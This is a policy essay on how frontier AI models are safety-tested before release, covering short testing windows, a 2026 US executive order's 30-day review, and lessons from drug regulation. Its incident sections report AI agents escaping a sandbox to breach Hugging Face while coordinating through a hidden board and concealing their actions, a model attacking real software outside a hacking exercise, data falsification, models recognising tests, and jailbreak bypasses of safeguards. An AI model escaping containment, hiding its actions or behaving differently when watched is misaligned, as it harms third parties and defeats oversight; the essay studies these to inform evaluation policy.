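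When time is short, testers seem most likely to complete automated tests and often drop follow-up work. AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra could hide misbehavior from the systems that monitor it. AISI completed four short tests but none of the planned tests in which the model works through a task with tools, so it could not judge whether Astra would evade a monitor in practice.

In another AISI test, Astra worked on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with instructions that did not say whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, it took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacking open-source software projects. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the network might be fake. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation. OpenAI released the model while AISI was still running experiments to find out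 whether that was the case.

Testers also need time to check fixes. In April 2026 AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a way past its safeguards that works on many forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testing had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Lack of time may not have been the reason.

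SecureBio fared better with GPT-6.2 Astra. It got the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One of its tests asks a model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all of these requests. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, this model refused only 2.1 percent. On November 6 OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request. SecureBio finished its report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

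The filters had already blocked these requests, so ordinary users would have been protected without the repair. The repair matters if somebody gets past the filters, or if OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. With three days, SecureBio might still have found the fault, but it could not have tested the repair.

### What testers say about short windows

Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on February 5, but Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. Apollo concluded that it would need to develop new experiments, which would take too long, and it "decided to not provide any formal assessment". Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model without an assessment from Apollo.

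Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and published its results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long OpenAI let the model reason, Astra stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. A model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test. Apollo warned that, given this and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. More time might have let Apollo design tests that Astra could not recognize, though running the same tests for longer would not have solved the problem.

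Similar complaints appeared in 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* summarizes the story, in which one tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and relied on automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Better tools do save time. The report also wasn't true of every tester, since METR had three weeks with o3 and four with GPT-5 that same year.

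Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that by July 2026 some testers had days where they used to have weeks. They also often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap, so even a long window might not have allowed a large test. Harder tests cost more, too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said an advanced hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

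Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that most of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. For the GPT-5.6 Sol report (METR, 2026), OpenAI let METR read the model's full reasoning and test a version without safeguards, which is more than most testers get. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

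### The Hugging Face breach

In late July 2026, during safety testing at OpenAI, hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, while they worked on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a practice target.

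Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. Testers often switch such safeguards off to learn what a model could do if somebody got past them, which also makes the model more dangerous during the test.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the live systems of other organizations. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, which had left the test systems connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic seems to have found the three only because it checked after the Hugging Face breach.

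A longer testing period would not have protected Hugging Face, because the testing itself caused the harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued on X that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a dangerous model can do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, outside testers need to see models earlier, which is a reason to place the testers inside the laboratories. The tests also need better isolation.

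### Ways around outside testing

Developers have several ways to put a model to use without full outside testing. No US law required outside testing when these cases occurred, so any circumvention in them was lawful.

A developer's staff usually use a new model first. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra internally before its release, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using those models for large software projects before release. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began requiring its models to pass an alignment check before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It also paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, so some of that work must have been running without them. OpenAI runs these checks itself, and an outside tester who gets three days just before launch cannot prevent harm from the months of internal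 use that came earlier.

Another shortcut is to give testers an earlier version of the model than the one the company releases. METR had GPT-4.5 for a week, but only as a checkpoint saved before the final version. Using earlier versions lets testing start sooner, and AISI has considered doing most of its work on them, though it says nobody has settled how similar they must be to the released model. The similarity matters because two versions built on the same underlying model can behave very differently. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, one such version refused 2 percent of a set of requests and another refused all of them.

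A company can also launch first and publish the safety results later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, 12 weeks after the launch, and outside experts kept testing until late June. AISI published its results on its hardest simulated company network on December 1, 2026, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts at the network and that a technical fault stopped the twelfth. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability at launch, so the results confirmed a known danger. Late publication also does not prove that the testing was late. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after launch, but OpenAI had them before then.

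A limited release can start before all the usual testers have seen the model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. But METR tested the model, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the same model was released generally, with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. So the limited release does not explain why Anthropic left AISI out.

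A limited release can also reduce risk, since fewer people have the model while the developer watches for problems, but it has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would go to a limited set of organizations first and to all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI held back the most advanced hacking abilities for longer.

The last route is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and modify it. The developer then cannot recall the model if later tests go badly. The evidence gathered so far includes no documented case of a developer doing this to avoid testing, but that reflects a lack of searching.

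### Did waiting cause the shortcuts?

In the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 cases, the companies cut testing short even though they chose how long it would last. No US law made developers wait for outside testers, and both cases came before the US government introduced its 30-day review window in 2026. If long reviews drive people to go around them, we would expect shortcuts where a law makes developers wait, so these cases don't fit that explanation.

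Competition better explains why outside testers get so little time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Their next flagship models came out on November 9 and 17. Each company had 10 or 11 weeks between flagships, and a four-week test before release would take up more than a third of that time. A company that skips most of the test can release its model weeks before a more careful rival.

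That evidence is circumstantial, and nobody seems to have checked whether testing windows shrink when a rival is about to launch. Competition also doesn't explain every case. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, but similar US organizations did, so politics may have mattered more than time. The US government had temporarily restricted exports of the previous Mythos model three months earlier, and Kelly reports fears that American developers are becoming protectionist.

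These cases suggest that developers would strongly resist a compulsory wait. A developer that won't voluntarily give testers four weeks would have the same commercial reasons to avoid a four-week wait set by law, perhaps by using the model internally or calling an early release a preview. The cases can't show whether a compulsory wait would lead to more circumvention, because none was in force.

State laws do not provide a test either, because they require companies to publish safety frameworks but impose no waiting period. A company could break its published promises, but it would not be doing so to avoid a wait. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them publish these and gives the government ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted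 similar frameworks.

Companies sometimes hold back a model despite competitive pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI did release another model from the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, up to seven weeks later than the release planned for GPT-6.1 Astra.

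No law forced OpenAI to do this, and it ran the tests itself. A developer's staff can work with a model for months, and their managers can stop a release. None of the outside testers above is known to have stopped a release, although SecureBio got a model changed. OpenAI's decision covered only the release, and it is unclear whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

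## The US government's review of AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began reviewing the most capable AI models before their release. No law required developers to take part, so officials and companies bargained over the length of the review, first during the drafting of an executive order and then for each model.

### Mythos and the 90-day draft

The first delay was Anthropic's own choice. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Anthropic feared that wide access would help hackers attack critical infrastructure.

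Officials were also alarmed, and in early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model before its release but have no power to block it. The draft executive order roughly followed this approach, with a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access for up to 90 days.

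At the pace Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models that fall, a developer that used the full 90-day window could have its next model ready before the government had finished reviewing the last one. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent three-month period in which six models came out and question whether CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could have kept up.

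Companies pushed for 14 days instead, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which cites The Information. By AISI's timetable, that would leave no time for the most thorough testing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, questioned the need for any government review. He said on his podcast in May that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Companies were doing so at the time, but on June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which shared an underlying model with the new Mythos 5 and had safeguards meant to block its most dangerous abilities.

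### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Semafor reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Musk and Meta said the conversations with Trump took place only after he had decided. The companies were also divided. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, and Anthropic had indicated that it favored voluntary vetting.

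Sacks also argued that a voluntary review could later become mandatory, a concern that shortening the 90-day window would not address. One source told Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that Trump "just hates regulation". But more than 60 conservative figures, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

Within two weeks, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had revived the order with the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI firms had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Trump felt that a 30-day window had enough support from industry, and he signed the order on June 2.

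None of these accounts includes an estimate of how long the tests would take. The limit of 30 calendar days seems to have been based on what companies would accept, although it happens to be close to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice recommends.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The section on AI models in the signed order differs little from the leaked draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The signed order replaces 90 days with 30 and makes small changes to the wording and the list of officials to consult.

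Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to models for at most "30 days before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The May draft had the same wording with 90 days. Press reports often describe the window instead as 30 days before public release.

Trusted partners are organizations that get a model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long they can have a model before everybody else gets it. A model could therefore spend 30 days with the government and another month with partners without exceeding any limit in the order. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* also notes that the practical delay can run longer than 30 days.

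The process has four steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
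3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it. The NSA also has a large role in setting the standard it applies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments, and acknowledges that this would take extra time.

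The order also rules out using its section on AI models to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the order does not make release depend on government approval. The window limits access, but the order does not require the government to reach a decision by day 30.

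But the ban on licensing applies only to that section. Another section preserves the powers federal agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

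Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that when it repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

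The case for intervening is that a bypass might also have allowed other harmful uses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have had one of the best hacking tools in existence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if the safeguards were easy to break, the risk could be large enough to prompt government intervention in other technologies.

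Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, rejected the government's case. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

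On the public evidence, Stamos and Anthropic have the better argument about this particular bypass. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the incident and found both extremely strong. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its evidence, so it is hard to tell whether officials knew of something worse.

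The directive is also secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. Some suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its AI.

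The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Besides the filter, the government got a promise from Anthropic of earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests. Anthropic had said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

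### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. That week its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that two White House offices had asked the company to start with a short list of partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

About 20 customers got access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, on June 26. OpenAI executives told WIRED that the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but they could not share how officials made their choices (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

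The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026) reports that officials argued GPT-5.6 was similar to Mythos in ability. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company accepted that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined it with other tools.

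OpenAI agreed to the limited release but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. That objection has some force, because defenders who are not approved customers have to wait while attackers keep using the tools they already have. But a general release would have given attackers the new model too. Whether a delay helps defenders or attackers more depends on how many of the attackers' likely targets are approved customers.

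OpenAI said it complied because this was the best path to a wider release. It may also have feared the consequences of refusing. According to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Lutnick's department had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier.

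OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was close to the two-week limit companies had reportedly wanted, but it came on top of whatever time the government had spent with the model before June 26.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the review was by now voluntary in name only. It cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", but that is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose a product for 19 days, so it did not have a free choice when the same department contacted it.

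### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and an official said they met the deadline. The White House decided not to publish the framework, but went over it on August 4 with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

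Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials asked for versions as close as possible to the ones companies would release. This prevents a developer from sending an early version that behaves differently from the final one, but the review also starts late, when each day of review is more likely to delay the launch.

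Models would stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with a log of who used them and limits on employees' access. Axios does not specify whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. Limits on government staff would only protect the developer's secrets, while limits on the developer's staff would restrict the internal use that can begin months before a release. That would make the 30 days much harder on a company whose engineers rely on the new model.

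The framework excludes open models, those with published weights, although the government could review them before release as easily as closed ones. A developer can therefore lawfully avoid review by giving its model away. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published.

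The reviews were no easier to follow than the rules. These are the lengths that the public record allows us to calculate, along with two models for which the length is missing:

| Model | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Offline for everybody, June 12 to July 1 | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Offline for everybody, June 12 to June 26, then back for some US organizations | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved customers only, June 26 to July 9 | 13 |
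| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Government access before release | Unpublished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary government review before the September 3 release | Unpublished |

The first two figures are the length of a ban that began after release, and the third is the length of a partner phase. None of them measures the order's 30-day window. All three episodes ended before the framework was ready, so the public record doesn't show whether the government has ever used its full 30 days.

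GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate for a review under the framework. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and would expand its own safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model 27 days later, but it was testing the model and improving its security during that time, so we can't attribute the delay to the government. Altman called the government's review a "productive process", according to AInauten's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. When he announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June, he had called it "bad news".

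The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and who has access to it. It seems not to have been published by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November, and neither release seems to have come with a public figure for how long the government's review took.

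The government probably did not have 30 days with the final version of OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI repaired the model in response to SecureBio's October 30 findings, nobody outside the company could have had the repaired version for more than 18 days before launch. The government could have spent 30 days on an earlier version. But to give it a full month with the final version, developers would have to stop fixing their models a month before launch, and a review that discouraged late repairs could make models less safe.

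### Who tests first, Washington or London

Britain's AISI was used to testing American models before release. In May, when the new window was still 90 days, a tech industry source raised with Axios the question of whether AISI would now have to wait. The order does not mention allied governments. If AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", under the order's wording US agencies test first and AISI gets the model up to 30 days later.

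Under such a rule, a developer that wants to launch soon after the US review would have little time left for AISI to test its model, even if nobody had decided to shut AISI out. AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 and its unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

OpenAI's decision to share Astra with AISI suggests that the framework does not ban all sharing with Britain. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the UK did not respond to Axios's requests for comment. Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question in October.

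### Did anyone go around the review?

The public record through early December contains no confirmed case of developers refusing to take part in the review, or timing or labeling their releases to avoid it, or of customers switching to models outside the government's reach. Any of these might have happened if long reviews drive people to circumvent them.

No major developer is known to have refused. OpenAI and Google gave the government early access to models, and Anthropic promised to expand the access it already gave. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order and almost two months before the framework was due. This timing is weak evidence of a rush to avoid review, because agencies had not yet built the process and Anthropic says it had been working with the government on the new approach for weeks.

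This record is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because a developer that never asks the NSA whether its model is covered leaves no public trace. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also can't tell whether a company has kept a model just below it, or whether a new version of a reviewed model needs its own review.

The clearest documented response to the proposed wait was lobbying. AI companies reportedly asked for 14 days instead of 90, and the resulting order allowed 30 days for review. Drug companies have also used political influence to shorten reviews, but they were trying to speed up an existing process, whereas AI developers helped set the length of their review before it began.

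There is also no evidence that customers switched to Chinese models. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Sacks warned, "This is how you lose the AI race", and predicted that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. But both American models were already back on general sale when Kimi K3 appeared, so it could not have won customers from them during the restrictions.

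A better test would use the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline. Its users could turn to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model. If a government delay sends people to Chinese models, Kimi's share of use should have risen after June 12 and fallen back after July 1. Companies that route requests to many models probably have the data, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. Even a rise would show only the effect of a sudden ban, which might differ from the effect of a predictable 30-day wait for a model that customers have not yet used.

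The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July of the opposite problems: developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Like Sacks's, these are predictions, and they are almost as hard to check because of the framework's secrecy.

### A short review or no settled process

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote their article on May 26, when the order seemed to be dead. They accepted that a 90-day window had real drawbacks. A developer that took part would ship later than one that didn't, and officials who helped choose the trusted partners could favor some companies. But they thought an order was worth these drawbacks, because without one the government would still get access to models, through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They warned that after a serious attack, a White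 House under pressure would improvise, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

The next month went much as they had feared, except that a report of a possible weakness was enough to trigger the intervention. Anthropic lost its new models overnight under a directive that outsiders could not read, and OpenAI had to negotiate its customer list. Neither company could have planned for this. If the government had asked for a fixed two weeks before launch, GPT-5.6 would have reached the public at about the same time, and OpenAI could have told its customers the date.

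The events of June test their argument only imperfectly, though, because Trump had already signed the order. The agencies had not finished the framework, so the process was not yet in operation. Even a finished framework might not have protected Fable 5, since the Commerce Department can restrict exports without it. Amazon's researchers found their bypass in a model already on sale, and no fixed testing period before release can guarantee that testers will find every bypass.

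Their argument does explain why developers could dislike a mandatory review and still want clear rules. Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers. It did so after three weeks in which it had lost more selling time to a rule with no published text than it would have lost under the 14-day window that companies had reportedly asked for.

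## Which drug lessons hold for AI testing

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on safety experiments. The FDA regulates drugs this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for aircraft designs. American AI developers face no such law, since Executive Order 14409 made the government's 2026 review voluntary, at least formally.

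### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, warned that approval regulation would fit AI badly if lawmakers simply copied it from drugs. A drug is a defined substance, but an AI product is hard to define because many companies and users shape what a model ends up doing. Nobody can estimate the probability of the worst harms, either. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval regulation for AI, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could solve some of these problems.

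Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more hopeful and proposes a full scheme based mainly on the FAA's. A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. It would describe the model, forecast its abilities and agree to security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed could be released, subject to conditions and later monitoring.

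Salvador argues that this is practical because developers train models in much the same way and few can afford to train the largest ones. Starting before training would also help protect models from theft. Salvador counts two deaths on US commercial flights since 2010, which is encouraging. But certification is only one reason for that record, and engineers understand aircraft failures much better than anyone understands AI models.

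The first difficulty Salvador lists is that developers might circumvent approval, for example by using an unapproved model internally. The others are writing a complete list of requirements, designing experiments that reliably test them, choosing which models to cover, and keeping the burden on developers low. The unknown harms that Carpenter and Ezell discuss make the list of requirements especially hard to complete, since a regulator can't demand a test for a danger nobody has thought of.

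### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, while someone with a capable model can use it to attack strangers. The case for right-to-try is that patients may accept a risk to themselves, but the people a model puts at risk usually haven't agreed to it. The number of early users is also a poor guide to the danger, because one customer who uses a model to break into hospital networks can do more harm than a million who use it to write emails.

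Patients want early access to drugs, but companies have reasons to refuse it, such as limited supply and the need to protect a future FDA approval. An AI developer can sell a new model as soon as it has the computing power to run it, and it has no later approval at stake. So an exception like right-to-try, which hardly any drug company used, could become the normal route for AI. But frontier developers are few and easy for a regulator to find, unlike the people selling peptides online.

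A drug also does nothing until somebody takes it, whereas a model can do damage during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the attack at more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. The group notes that OpenAI's staff had to decide how to supervise the models, what to do when they found the models coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume training. A review just before release would come too late to affect any of those decisions.

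Some AI models, unlike drugs, can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this could make a deceptive model look harmless. A larger AI test may then just repeat the same misleading result, whereas a larger drug trial usually gives a more reliable one.

Drugs stay the same for years, but this fall Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model within 11 weeks of its previous one. An approval that covered only the exact version tested would soon be out of date.

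Whether a model is harder to recall than a drug depends on how the developer releases it. In 1937 a US company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. Salvador recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it, and that more than 100 people died. By contrast, Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline for everyone on the day the government restricted it, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. But Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that weights are software, so people can copy and distribute them at will. Inspectors therefore cannot collect every copy of a model once the developer has published its weights.

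### What a wait costs

METR measures a model's progress by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. During a wait of *d* days, the frontier therefore moves by a factor of 2^(*d*/110):

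| Wait | Where the length comes from | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | What AI companies reportedly asked for | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409 | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | The draft of that order | 1.8 times |
| 10 months | The FDA's target for a standard drug | About 7 times |

Suppose the best models can do 20-hour tasks when a review starts. After 30 days the best models could do tasks of about 24 hours, and after 90 days about 35 hours. If the review took as long as the FDA's, models would be several generations old when they were released, so the drug timetable itself does not carry over to AI.

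If every developer waits 30 days, users will always have models a month older than they could have had. The gap does not keep growing, because developers can work on the next model during the wait. It would keep growing if the review also limited internal use, as the government's August framework may, because developers increasingly rely on their newest models to build the next ones.

A developer loses more if it waits alone, because its rivals move ahead in the meantime. But 30 days is less than half the time between flagship releases, so the developer would fall behind by less than one generation. The loss from waiting alone is a stronger argument for making all developers wait equally than against waiting at all.

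These factors do not measure lost benefits. A model that can do tasks 1.2 times as long is not necessarily 1.2 times as useful, and the extra ability could make it dangerous. The trend also comes largely from software tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics and cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So developers can't yet rely on models to shorten a review by designing the tests.

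A fixed wait would become more burdensome if progress sped up. If task length doubled every 55 days, the frontier would advance by a factor of 1.5 during a 30-day wait and 3.1 during a 90-day wait. METR's work at Anthropic, summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that progress could speed up. METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A law that fixed the number of days would therefore need regular revision.

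### Starting tests during training

The FDA examines a drug's animal data before the first person takes it, and can stop the trial. The equivalent for AI would be to examine a model before the developer's own staff and automated systems start relying on it. Marius Hobbhahn argues that release is no longer the main barrier to harm, which also supports examining models before internal use.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for starting external testing early. First, a misaligned model might do serious damage inside its developer, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Third, models that recognize when they are being tested are harder to judge from outside. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion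 because it sells such assessments, but the Hugging Face breach supports it.

Testing continuously would be expensive, so a regulator would need to decide when to test. AISI suggests testing a model when it beats the previous best model on general benchmarks, even if it is still in training. This would focus testing on the models that pose the newest risks, but it could miss a model with average overall scores and one unusual, dangerous skill.

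Earlier testing is also risky because testers often turn safeguards off. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but it is hard to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than its builders. The case for testing during training rests on evidence from AI, mainly a few incidents, and on the FDA's long practice of checking drugs before people are exposed to them. Neither shows how much harm earlier outside tests would prevent.

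### Assessors inside the laboratories

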